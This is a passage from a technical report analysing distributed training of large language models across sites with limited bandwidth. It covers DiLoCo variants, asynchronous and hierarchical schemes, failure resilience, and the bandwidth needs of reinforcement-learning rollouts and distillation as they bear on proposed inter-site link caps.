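| 1.5 billion | 16 | Koneputugodage and colleagues | Loss |
| 2 billion | 16 | Decoupled DiLoCo | Benchmark scores |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | Charles and colleagues | Loss, tuned settings |
| 9 billion | 8 | Decoupled DiLoCo | Benchmark scores |
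| 10 billion | 4 | Charles and colleagues | Loss, predicted settings |

No test in the table comes near the scale of Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, which would train a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 sites. That model is about 7,000 times larger than the largest one in the table, and no test of a model above 1 billion parameters used more than 16 replicas.

### Combining the updates differently

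Averaging shortens the outer gradients, so Decoupled DiLoCo proposes *radial-directional averaging*, which averages their lengths and directions separately. Suppose two sites have outer gradients of (0.10, 0) and (0, 0.06) for a pair of weights. The plain average is (0.05, 0.03), with a length of 0.058. Radial-directional averaging gives (0.057, 0.057), which has the mean length of the two gradients, 0.08, and points halfway between them. Sending the lengths adds less than 0.05% to the traffic.

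The team compared the methods on a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens. They treated the embeddings, the part of the model that turns tokens into lists of numbers, separately because the outer gradients there were often not at right angles. Scores are averages over seven text and seven vision benchmarks, and higher is better.

| Method for most weights | Method for embeddings | M = 8, text | M = 8, vision | M = 16, text | M = 16, vision |
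|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 54.1 | 34.2 | 52.7 | 28.2 |
| Radial-directional | Plain | 54.4 | 37.6 | 54.5 | 33.6 |
| Radial-directional | Radial-directional | 55.1 | 35.6 | 52.7 | 33.9 |

Radial-directional averaging made a clear difference only with 16 replicas, and even then the vision score was lower than with eight. Some of the gain may come from a larger step rather than better directions. If the outer gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles, the method is equivalent to plain averaging with an outer learning rate √M times higher, where M is the number of replicas. With 16 replicas, that is four times higher. A developer could raise the learning rate without using the new method.

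With radial-directional averaging, the team found that eight replicas roughly matched data-parallel training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In one pair of runs with 5 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, DiLoCo scored 69.8 on text and 58.8 on vision, while data-parallel training scored 70.1 and 58.7. This is encouraging, but the scores are too noisy to reveal a 1% rise in loss. In the table above, changing only how the embeddings were averaged moved the text score by up to 1.8 points.

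Horoi and colleagues borrowed a different technique from *model merging*, which combines separately fine-tuned models into one. Their method, IsoLoCo, splits the averaged update to each weight matrix into independent directions and sets all their strengths to the mean. This stops a few strong directions from dominating the update. They report that IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo at several model sizes and that its advantage widened as they added replicas. With 32 or more replicas, IsoLoCo with the Muon optimizer inside each replica gave the lowest loss of all the methods they tried.

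Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the merging rule behind IsoLoCo did worse than both plain and radial-directional averaging, and suggests that the rule suits models that have trained apart for many steps. That does not explain the disagreement with Horoi and colleagues well, because the replicas in Decoupled DiLoCo synchronised each part of the model every 24 steps, close to the 30 steps that Horoi and colleagues used. Tuning may matter more. Some of the merging rules needed outer learning rates above 2, well outside the usual range, so a test with ordinary settings would underrate them.

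Changing the optimizer inside each replica deals with the problem earlier. For a fixed total amount of noise, the noise in the worst direction is smallest when the noise is equal in every direction. Belilovsky and colleagues therefore favour optimizers that even out the noise, which is called *whitening*. In tests with 8 to 96 replicas, two such optimizers, SOAP and SPlus, had up to 6% less degradation relative to data-parallel training than existing methods at 96 replicas. Every optimizer they tried came closer to its data-parallel baseline as the model and the amount of data grew.

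Another improvement for AdamW takes less computation. AdamW estimates each gradient's typical size with a running average, and the common setting of 0.95 halves the weight of old steps about every 14 steps. A replica with an eighth of the batch therefore bases its estimate on an eighth as much text. Raising the setting to about 0.994 makes the average cover eight times as many steps, and so the same number of tokens. With this kind of adjustment, IsoLoCo with an Adam optimizer could outperform MuLoCo, which uses Muon, an optimizer that needs more computation.

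### Exchanging with only a few other sites

Sites could also average with only some of the others at each outer step, as in *NoLoCo* (2025). In tests on models with 125 million to 6.8 billion parameters, it converged up to 4% faster than DiLoCo. Its training steps took half as long as DiLoCo's over 1 Gbps links and a quarter as long over 100 Mbps links. The speedup depends on how much the delays between machines vary, so sites on steady, dedicated fibre would probably gain less.

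Cagnasso and colleagues tested a later method, GASLoC, in which each site exchanges weights with one or two randomly chosen peers per round. The choice changes every round, so each site's progress gradually spreads to the rest, but the replicas are never quite identical. Their losses with H = 30 were:

| Parameters | Replicas | DiLoCo | Two peers | One peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 8 | 3.30 | 3.32 | 3.34 |
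| 134 million | 16 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.49 |
| 134 million | 32 | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |
| 551 million | 8 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 2.67 |
| 551 million | 16 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.81 |

Exchanging with peers never beat full averaging here, and the gap mostly widened with more replicas. In a ring all-reduce, each site already sends fewer than two copies of the update, so exchanging with two peers saves no bandwidth and exchanging with one saves at most half. A developer could halve the traffic more simply by doubling H, since even going from 30 to 100 steps raised the loss only slightly in Douillard and colleagues' two-replica tests. GASLoC is mainly useful when one site has a much slower link, because the others do not have to wait for it.

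*Hierarchical* grouping keeps full averaging but reduces the number of replicas. Sites that are close together or have fast links between them synchronise at every step and act as one replica, and DiLoCo is used only between groups. Pairing eight sites would leave four replicas, which would cut the penalty from 1.1% to 0.3% for a model with 2.4 billion parameters. This estimate is calculated from Charles and colleagues' table, not from a test of a grouped run.

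The links between sites in the same group would need enough bandwidth for data-parallel training, about 400 times what DiLoCo needs with H = 100, 4-bit numbers and full overlap. A bandwidth cap on the links between every pair of sites would rule out such groups. If the cap applied only to long-distance or cross-border links, a developer could build a few regional groups and limit the quality loss to that of two or four replicas instead of 20.

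## Training without waiting for slow or failed sites

Sending data in the background lets sites keep training during a transfer, but in most of the methods above the sites must still stay in step, so one that falls behind or temporarily loses its link delays all the others.

Suppose eight sites take the same number of steps per round, and one runs 20% slower than the others. The other seven finish early and wait, so the run uses 82% of the combined computing power (8 × 0.8 / 7.8). If one site goes offline for an hour and the rest wait for it, the run loses eight site-hours instead of one.

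If developers know in advance that a site is slower, they can give it a smaller share of the batch in data-parallel training or fewer steps per round in DiLoCo. Neither adjustment helps when hardware fails or a link becomes congested without warning. To avoid delays in those cases, the sites have to train without waiting for one another.

### Asynchronous local SGD and stale updates

In *asynchronous local SGD*, a central server holds the shared weights. Each site fetches them, trains alone for H steps and sends back its outer gradient. The server applies it immediately and returns the new weights, so no site waits for another. But other sites' updates have usually changed the shared weights while the site was training. The *staleness* of an update is the number of other updates the server has applied since the site fetched its weights.

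Staleness grows quickly when replicas run at different speeds. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model with five replicas that took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step. The fastest supplied 58% of all updates, with an average staleness of 0.7. The two slowest together supplied 12%, with average staleness of about 14 and 17. The model therefore learned mostly from the fastest replica's data, and the slow replicas' updates were based on weights that the server had long since replaced.

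Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, found that asynchrony hurt training even when all the replicas ran at the same speed. They traced the problem to the outer momentum. Suppose four sites return the same outer gradient Δ, the momentum coefficient μ is 0.9 and no momentum has built up yet. Synchronous DiLoCo applies the average once, which moves the weights by 1.9 times Δ (before the outer learning rate). If the server instead applies four quarter-size updates in a row, the weights move by 3.04 times Δ, because each update also repeats part of the ones before it. Any momentum from earlier rounds would also fade to 66% of its value instead of 90%. A lower outer learning rate would correct the size of the step but not the faster fading.

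In their remedy, the server still applies each outer gradient immediately but updates the momentum only once every few arrivals, using the average of those gradients. Slower replicas also take fewer steps per round, so that all replicas finish at about the same time. The table gives perplexities for a 20-million-parameter model trained with four replicas, starting from a partly trained model.

| Method | Equal speeds | Very uneven speeds |
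|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, synchronous | 41.35 | 41.35 |
| Asynchronous, no corrections | 44.27 | 44.27 |
| Asynchronous, both corrections | 41.27 | 41.13 |

Without corrections, asynchrony raised the loss by about 0.07, and uneven speeds did not increase this penalty. At equal speeds the corrected method is identical to DiLoCo, so its small lead there is numerical error, and its lead at uneven speeds may be little more than that. The largest model tested had 150 million parameters. The uncorrected penalty did not shrink as the models grew, unlike most of DiLoCo's other penalties.

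Longer delays could do much more damage. In *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay*, Shah and Sun (2026) delayed every update by a fixed number of rounds. With DiLoCo's usual outer optimizer, a 25-million-parameter model reached a loss of 8.0 without delay and 85 with a delay of four rounds, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 241 with a delay of eight. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give 10.8, so training had collapsed in both delayed runs. Shah and Sun's optimizer, which shrinks each update according to its age, reached 9.9 with a delay of eight rounds and 7.4 with sixteen.

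These results are weak evidence about real runs. Each 1-billion-parameter run lasted only 150 rounds of eight steps, and even the successful ones ended with losses close to those from random guessing. A delay of sixteen rounds also did better than a delay of eight, which should not happen. Shah and Sun note that production runs have much shorter delays. Still, the experiments suggest that an outer optimizer tuned for synchronous training may fail suddenly rather than gradually as updates get older.

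A central server also concentrates traffic at one site. If one of eight sites hosts the server, it receives seven copies of the model and sends seven in each round, while a site in a ring sends fewer than two. If a bandwidth cap applied to each site's total traffic, the server's site would reach it first.

### A server at each site

*HALoS* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduced this traffic by adding a second level of servers. Each site has a local server, which merges updates from the replicas at that site over the fast internal network. After every 32 updates, the local server sends the accumulated change to a global server, and training at the site continues while it waits for the reply. When the global weights arrive, the local server blends them with its own in a mix of 25% global and 75% local.

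Kim and colleagues trained real models of 70 to 410 million parameters but simulated the elapsed time. Their setup had 16 replicas at four sites, with links of 0.12 to 0.94 Gbps between sites and 100 Gbps within them. The fastest replica ran about eight times as fast as the slowest. The table shows what each method needed to train the 410-million-parameter model to the same loss.

| Method | Time relative to HALoS | Training tokens |
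|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 7.5 | 12.3 billion |
| DiLoCo, fewer steps for slow replicas | 3.9 | 10.8 billion |
| Asynchronous local SGD | 2.1 | 16.1 billion |
| HALoS | 1.0 | 11.8 billion |

Asynchronous local SGD finished well ahead of DiLoCo but used 31% more tokens, so the extra compute offset part of the time saved. HALoS avoided most of this extra compute. In a longer test with 160 million parameters, it was 68.6 times faster than synchronising at every step and matched the benchmark scores, though it trained on 223 billion tokens instead of 207 billion.

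The sevenfold gain over DiLoCo depends on the extreme differences in speed between the simulated replicas. If every replica ran the same number of steps per round, they would use only 19% of their combined computing power even with instantaneous links, so uneven hardware alone could account for a fivefold slowdown. Giving slow replicas fewer steps cut DiLoCo's time almost in half. Streaming DiLoCo sends data during computation, but none of the DiLoCo baselines did. A developer whose sites run at similar speeds and send data while computing would have much less to gain.

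HALoS was also sensitive to how replicas were divided among servers. Training diverged when the four sites had two, four, four and six replicas, with one local server per site. It worked when each server managed exactly two replicas, which required up to three servers at a site.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (April 2026) describes the most complete system of this kind. Its replicas, called *learners*, never wait for one another, but the system still merges several of them at a time, which avoids much of the trouble with applying updates one by one.

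Like Streaming DiLoCo, it sends the model in fragments. There are 24 of roughly equal size, with one due at every step (H = 24). A central synchroniser, the *syncer*, holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips, and is split into one part per replica. The parts use an all-reduce to combine each fragment, so no single site has to carry all the traffic.

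1. Each replica trains on its own data. After every step, it reports to the syncer how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits until a minimum number of replicas, the *quorum* K, have reported. In most of the experiments, K was 1.
3. The syncer then waits a little longer, for a *grace window*, so that replicas slightly behind can join.
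4. It collects the fragment from all the replicas that reported, merges their changes into a weighted average, and applies the outer optimizer.
5. It sends the result to the replicas, which overwrite their copy of the fragment when it arrives. They keep training throughout.

A synchronisation must finish within two steps. With one-second steps, if reaching the quorum takes 0.3 seconds and the exchange takes 0.7, one second is spare. The grace window can use up to one step of this spare time without delaying any site.

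Each replica's weight in the average is c × (c/s), where c is the number of tokens and s the number of steps since it last received the fragment. Suppose one site has half as many chips as the others. If it keeps the same batch size and takes half as many steps, its weight is half of theirs. If it halves the batch size and takes as many steps as the others, its weight is a quarter of theirs, although it has processed as many tokens as in the first case. Replicas that process their tokens in fewer steps get more weight because their gradients are less noisy.

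A replica that stalls briefly continues from its old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long failure, a replica copies the current weights and AdamW's two running averages from a healthy replica while the others keep training. This copy contains three numbers per parameter, so sending it within one round adds about three times the usual outgoing traffic, and more if the usual traffic is compressed.

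On a capped link, the copy could be the hardest part. For the 405-billion-parameter model, it would be 19 terabits at 16 bits per number. Sending it would take nearly nine hours over the 0.62 Gbps link that was just sufficient at H = 100 with full overlap, while a round lasts 43 minutes. The site could restart from its own saved copy instead, but the weights in that copy would be older.

### Bandwidth and model quality

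The team simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight sites. With one-second steps, data-parallel training needed 198 Gbps to reach 95% utilisation, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit numbers or 3.3 Gbps with 16-bit numbers. With five-second steps, data-parallel training needed 40 Gbps and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.17 Gbps with 4-bit numbers.

The 0.84 Gbps figure looks too low. One fragment at 4 bits is about 0.83 gigabits, and in a one-way ring of eight sites, which the data-parallel figure also assumes, each link carries 1.75 times that amount. With a fragment due every second, each link would need about 1.4 Gbps, and the saving over data-parallel training would be about 140-fold instead of 236-fold. The simulation may have let each fragment use the whole link for two steps, although two fragments are always in transit. Almost all of the saving comes from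 synchronising every 24 steps, sending 4-bit numbers and overlapping communication with computation, as in Streaming DiLoCo. Asynchrony removes waiting, but each site still has to send its changes to the whole model once per round.

Using fewer than 4 bits per number would not have helped. With 8 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model and simulated failures, 4-bit traffic raised the loss by 0.09% compared with 16-bit traffic, while 2-bit traffic raised it by 32% and 1-bit traffic by 83%.

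As noted earlier, eight replicas roughly matched data-parallel training at three model sizes. The average benchmark scores were:

| Parameters | Tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, Decoupled | Vision, data-parallel | Vision, Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

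The text scores are the same within the noise, but the vision scores are 0.6 to 2.1 points lower at all three model sizes, which is consistent with a small quality penalty. Longer training may close the gap, since the 2-billion-parameter model was still 0.4 points behind on vision with ten times as many tokens but 1.5 points ahead with fifty times as many. Google also used the system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions.

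### Sites of different speeds

The team tested uneven hardware by training the 2-billion-parameter model with four replicas on one generation of Google's TPU chips and four on another. The slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation in speed.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 replicas | Off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
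| 1 replica | Off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 replica | On | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

*Goodput* is the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. Unlike compute utilisation as defined above, it also accounts for time lost to failures and slow hardware. Waiting for all eight replicas reduced goodput by 16%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, no replica waited, but the syncer often merged a single replica at a time and the model was much worse, with its vision score falling by almost a third. The grace window restored quality without losing any training time, because it used only spare time while the replicas kept training.

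The mixed run finished its steps about 19% faster than a synchronous one, at similar quality. A developer who knew the speeds beforehand could probably get much of that gain by adjusting batch sizes instead, but asynchronous training also handles speed differences that nobody can predict.

Decoupled DiLoCo also makes it easier to use chips that are available only some of the time. The team started with four replicas and periodically added up to twelve more, keeping the total compute fixed. Doubling the number of replicas for half of the compute shortened training to 75% of the original time, and quadrupling it shortened training to 62%. In the same two tests, data-parallel training took 102% and 80% of its original time, because it had to stop to send the model to the new replicas and then exchange gradients over slow links. The times for Decoupled DiLoCo are exactly what you would calculate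 by assuming no overhead, so they are best treated as an upper limit on the benefit. At the largest increase, the loss was 0.23% higher.

### Simulated failures at a million chips

If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In ordinary data-parallel training, one failure stops the whole run. *Elastic* training drops the block of chips containing the failed one and continues, but the whole cluster still pauses to reorganise, and again when the block returns. With independent replicas, only the affected replica pauses.

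The team simulated this with one failure per chip per year and pauses lasting tens of seconds. The table shows the resulting goodput.

| Training method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 replicas | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 replicas | 96% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
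| 8 replicas | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 replicas | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

As a rule of thumb, M replicas achieve the same goodput as one elastic data-parallel run with 1/M as many chips. For example, eight replicas on 1.2 million chips in total and a single run on 150,000 chips both reach 88% goodput.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for non-elastic training. Google had already described elastic training in 2025, so the elastic figure of 58% is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the gain is about 1.5-fold instead of more than threefold.

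The failures did not noticeably damage the models. At the failure rate for 1.2 million chips, the 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens kept its text score of 69.8, and its vision score fell from 58.8 to 58.6. The team trained the models on roughly a thousand chips and imitated the larger cluster by shrinking the batch whenever a simulated block of chips went offline.

### Does better reliability make up for slow links?

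A 1.5-fold gain in goodput would make up for a lot of lost bandwidth, but it comes from dividing the chips into independent replicas, which don't have to be in different cities. A developer with 1.2 million chips at one site could divide them into eight replicas and get the same 88% goodput, with a far faster network between replicas than a developer with eight sites would have.

A single-site developer might decline to split its chips into eight replicas because doing so reduces model quality. Epoch AI estimates that using eight replicas is equivalent to cutting training compute 1.5-fold, which would cancel the whole gain at 1.2 million chips. At 150,000 chips, goodput rises only from 88% to 98%, so the developer would be clearly worse off. But a single site can stop at two or four replicas. Four would give 82% goodput at 1.2 million chips, and using four raised the loss by only about 0.3%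 in Charles and colleagues' tests on models with 2.4 to 10 billion parameters. A developer with 20 sites has to use 20 replicas, unless some of the sites have links fast enough to train as one.

In general, one site can use any method that several sites can, so with the same chips it should never do worse. Several sites would be more reliable only when a whole site can fail, for example in a power cut. The simulation models failures of individual chips, so it doesn't measure how much several sites would help in that case.

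The size of the gain also depends on assumptions that the team did not take from measurements. They call one failure per chip per year "aggressive" and say they chose the numbers of chips arbitrarily. A cluster's failure rate is the number of chips divided by the average time between failures of one chip, so the same table can be used for more reliable hardware. If each chip failed once every eight years, 1.2 million chips would fail as often as the 150,000 in the first column, and eight replicas would achieve 98% against 88% for elastic training. The gain would shrink from 1.5-fold to 1.1-fold. Shorter pauses would reduce it further, since elastic training loses most of its time reorganising.

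The mixed-hardware test is the more useful result for a link cap. It indicates that a developer with uneven sites or unreliable links can avoid most of the waiting with little loss of quality, at least with eight replicas and 2 billion parameters. A rule-maker should therefore not count on delays and outages at individual sites to add much to the slowdown from the cap itself.

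## Bandwidth needs of reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program scores each attempt, or *rollout*, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Every site changes the weights in pre-training, but in RL most of the chips only use them to generate rollouts. Sites that only generate rollouts don't have to synchronise with one another, so slow links reduce their efficiency much less.

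### What crosses the links

Suppose one site, the *trainer*, updates the weights, and the other sites generate rollouts. The trainer sends out new weights after each update, and the rollout sites send back text and scores. In *synchronous* RL, the rollout sites wait for the new weights before generating more. In *asynchronous* RL, they keep generating with the old weights, so the trainer trains on rollouts from slightly older versions of the model.

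The weights make up nearly all of this traffic. DeepSeek v3's 671 billion parameters come to 5.4 terabits at 8 bits each, so refreshing them every 10 minutes takes about 9 Gbps for each receiving site. A token of text takes about 16 bits, so a million tokens per second need 16 Mbps, about 560 times less. The score adds one number per rollout. If the sites also return the probability of every token as a 32-bit number, the return traffic triples to 48 Mbps.

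Each rollout site needs only one copy of the weights, which it can pass to all its chips over its internal network. The trainer's connection can be a tighter limit, because sending the weights directly to ten sites would take 90 Gbps. If each site instead passes them on to the next, no link has to carry more than one copy.

The return traffic can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2 model with RL, starting from Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), small rounding differences can make the trainer pick different experts from those used to generate a token, which adds noise to the update. The rollout sites therefore also returned which experts each token used in each layer, and the trainer reused those choices.

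DeepSeek v3 uses 8 of 256 experts in each of 58 layers, so listing the experts used takes 3,712 bits per token. At a million tokens per second, sending the tokens with these lists would take 3.7 Gbps instead of 16 Mbps. That is less than the 9 Gbps for sending the full weights, but far more than sending only the weight changes would take.

### How old the weights may be

An asynchronous run can use less bandwidth by refreshing the weights less often, but the rollouts then come from older versions of the model. Suppose the trainer sends a new version every n steps, the transfer takes all n steps, and the rollout sites need one step to generate a batch. With n = 1, the sites receive version 10 when the trainer has just finished version 11. By the time they have generated a batch, the trainer has finished version 12, so the rollouts are two steps behind. In general, the oldest rollouts are 2n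 steps behind. For the 671-billion-parameter model with 10-minute steps, this gives:

| Refresh interval | Oldest rollouts | Bandwidth per receiving site |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2 steps behind | 9 Gbps |
| Every 2 steps | 4 steps behind | 4.5 Gbps |
| Every 4 steps | 8 steps behind | 2.2 Gbps |

Epoch AI puts the usual lag in asynchronous RL at 2 to 5 steps. In the main experiment on the effect of this lag, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025, *INTELLECT-2*) repeated an existing synchronous run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but let the rollouts fall up to four steps behind. Rewards rose just as they had in the synchronous run. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*) cite a recommended limit of eight steps.

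These step counts are hard to compare. In the main INTELLECT-2 run, each "step" included eight updates to the weights, so a two-step lag was 16 updates. But its learning rate was a tenth of the one Miahi and Belilovsky used, so each update probably changed the weights less. How far the weights have moved probably matters more than the number of steps.

A test with 1.5 billion parameters is also weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger. In INTELLECT-2's preparatory runs, the 32-billion-parameter models became unstable while smaller ones stayed stable. Jaghouar and colleagues attributed this to several causes other than stale weights, but a model that is already close to collapse may tolerate less delay. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that a lag of several steps harms quality, and they limit their own system to a lag of one step.

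### INTELLECT-2

In 2025, Prime Intellect used RL to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, starting from the model QwQ-32B. A central cluster updated the weights, while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own machines. Epoch AI counts more than 800 of these machines and calls INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralised RL run as of December 2025.

At each step, the trainer sent 62 GB of weights through a network of relay servers. The transfer took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps. The trainer's own work took 21 to 22 minutes per step, so the new weights arrived before it had finished, and rollouts were two steps behind. If only the link had delayed the run, a synchronous version would have computed for about 60% of the time (22 of 36 minutes).

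Each step used 4,096 rollouts, none longer than about 32,000 tokens, so their text came to at most 270 MB, or 1/230 the size of the weights. In the run with longer answers, the machines took about 29 minutes after a broadcast to produce a full batch. Jaghouar and colleagues report almost no idle time, but these figures suggest that the trainer sometimes waited for rollouts. More volunteers could have prevented these waits without a faster link.

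The finished model scored slightly higher than QwQ-32B on maths and programming tests, for example 78.8 against 76.6 on the 2024 AIME maths competition, and lower on a test of following instructions. The result shows that the method works at 32 billion parameters, but not how much the delay reduced quality, because there was no matching run at a single site.

### Sending only the weights that changed

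Jaghouar and colleagues sent every weight to the rollout sites at every step. Most of that traffic was probably unnecessary, because RL updates are so small that nearly all the weights are unchanged after rounding.

Rollout sites usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, each update moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 20 updates in the same direction to reach the next value. Near 0.5, it takes about 1,300. The trainer keeps its own weights at 32 bits, so small changes accumulate there and reach the rollout sites when the rounded BF16 value changes.

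The trainer can therefore compare each new set of BF16 weights with the last one and send only the new values and their positions. Each rollout site then has exactly the weights it would have received in a full transfer, so the compression doesn't reduce quality. Pre-training can't save as much bandwidth this way, because its learning rates are around 0.0001, according to Ruan and colleagues, and most weights change much more often.

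Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 1% of BF16 weights changed per update in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how this share depends on the number format in a 30-billion-parameter model. At each synchronisation, 2.4% of weights changed in FP16 (another 16-bit format), 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format, compared with more than 99% in the trainer's 32-bit copy.

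The table shows how much this reduces the data sent per refresh.

| Work | Parameters | Full weights | Changes only | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 GB | 0.11 GB | 130× |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 GB | 0.2 GB | 79× |
| Peng and colleagues | 30 billion | 44.5 GB | 2.5–2.9 GB | 16× |
| Hu and colleagues | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 31 GB | 43× |
| Fireworks AI | 1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 22 GB | 50× |

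*AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest saving. Just under 2% of the model's weights changed, twice the share that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, and each changed weight took more than 4 bytes to send, compared with about 1.5 in their results. Hu and colleagues' figure is for uncompressed changes, and they expect compression to roughly double the saving.

Several of these systems have run over slow links:

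- Miahi and Belilovsky's method supplied rollout machines over the public internet during live training runs. For a 7-billion-parameter model that computes for 50 seconds between refreshes, they calculate that 90% utilisation takes 0.2 Gbps instead of 20 Gbps.
- Ruan and colleagues trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions, over links of 1 to 10 Gbps. Throughput came within 8.91% of an ideal single datacenter with a fast network.
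- Peng and colleagues limited the bandwidth between clusters to between 0.1 and 10 Gbps. At 0.1 Gbps, sending their full 30-billion-parameter model would take about an hour, and sending the changes would take under four minutes.

The evidence for trillion-parameter models comes mostly from companies with products to sell. The Composer 2 run used GPUs in three regions, and its rollout clusters in the US and Europe downloaded the weight changes from ordinary cloud storage. Cursor puts these changes at "a handful of gigabytes" per step. Its supplier, Fireworks AI, gives the larger average in the table in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, based on what it calls a sample setup. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* identifies the checkpoint in that setup as having a trillion parameters at 8 bits. Another vendor, Baseten, claims in *Optimizing delta weight syncs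 for managed rollouts* that changes to the GLM-5.3 model reach separate clusters around the world in under 40 seconds.

A site can use the changes only if it already has the previous version, so developers also send full copies from time to time. Fireworks AI reports 94% less traffic over 50 steps, compared with the 98% that sending only changes would save. Two full copies and 48 sets of changes would produce the 94% figure, and the full copies would then make up about two-thirds of the remaining traffic.

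Researchers at Nvidia and Aalto University are working on recovery from failed transfers, which would reduce the need for full copies. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending a full trillion-parameter model between two of Amazon's cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes. Their system sent only the changes, which was 12 to 40 times faster for models of 30 billion to a trillion parameters. They set the share of changed weights to 3% or 5% in this test, but real updates to the six models they measured changed at most 1.2%.

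If the changes to DeepSeek v3 came to 2% of its 671 GB, as in the Fireworks AI example, a refresh every 10 minutes would take 0.18 Gbps instead of 9. Refreshing less often saves more, because many weights change repeatedly. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, less than 2% of weights differed after eight updates, versus about 1% after one. If larger models behave the same way, the changes from four steps would be at most twice as big as those from one. Refreshing every four steps would then take about 90 Mbps, with rollouts up to eight steps old.

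At these rates, the expert choices would become the biggest flow. At a million tokens per second, they would take 20 times the 0.18 Gbps needed for the weights. On a capped link, the developer would have to compress them or let the trainer choose its own experts, which would make the updates noisier.

### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also use a model to write training text for another model. This needs even less bandwidth than RL because the model that writes the text doesn't change, so each site has to receive its weights only once. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-1 project published two million reasoning traces that contributors generated with DeepSeek-R1. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these would total 40 GB, less than one full copy of INTELLECT-2's weights.

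Text traffic stays small even at the largest scale anyone has proposed. If other sites generated all 2,000 trillion tokens for Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design during the 100-day run, the text would arrive at about 3.7 Gbps, 1.6 million times less than the 6 Pbps that pre-training would need between neighbouring sites.

Some forms of *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", need more bandwidth. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone, but it learns more from each token if it is also trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible token. DeepSeek v3 has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens. The table gives the calculated bandwidth for using it as the teacher at a million tokens per second.

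| Data sent for each token | Bits per token | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| The text only | 16 | 16 Mbps |
| The text and the 20 likeliest tokens, with probabilities | about 680 | 0.7 Gbps |
| The teacher's last internal vector | 115,000 | 115 Gbps |
| All output probabilities, at 16 bits each | 2.1 million | 2.1 Tbps |

Sending all the probabilities takes about 130,000 times as much bandwidth as sending the text. But the teacher calculates those probabilities from a vector of 7,168 numbers, using one matrix. If the student's site has that matrix, it can receive just the vector and recompute the probabilities, which cuts the traffic 18-fold.

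The developer can avoid nearly all of the traffic by copying the teacher to the student's site. At 8 bits, the copy is a single transfer of 5.4 terabits, which takes 10 minutes at 9 Gbps or 15 hours at 100 Mbps. The other sites then send only text, and the copied teacher rereads it to produce the probabilities. This shifts some computing to the student's site. Reading a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it with a model of the same size, so a teacher more than three times larger than the student would need more computing there than the student. A link cap would therefore increase the computing needed for this kind of distillation without preventing it.

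### How much of the compute needs little bandwidth

The larger the share of a developer's compute that goes to rollouts and synthetic data, the less a link cap can slow it. There is little public evidence on this share for frontier models. Epoch AI expects much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's compute to go to these uses rather than pre-training, but gives no percentage.

There is better evidence on how compute is split within RL. Jiang and colleagues put rollouts at over 70% of the running time of RL on multi-step tasks. In INTELLECT-2, the rollout machines used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as the trainer, or about 80% of the total.

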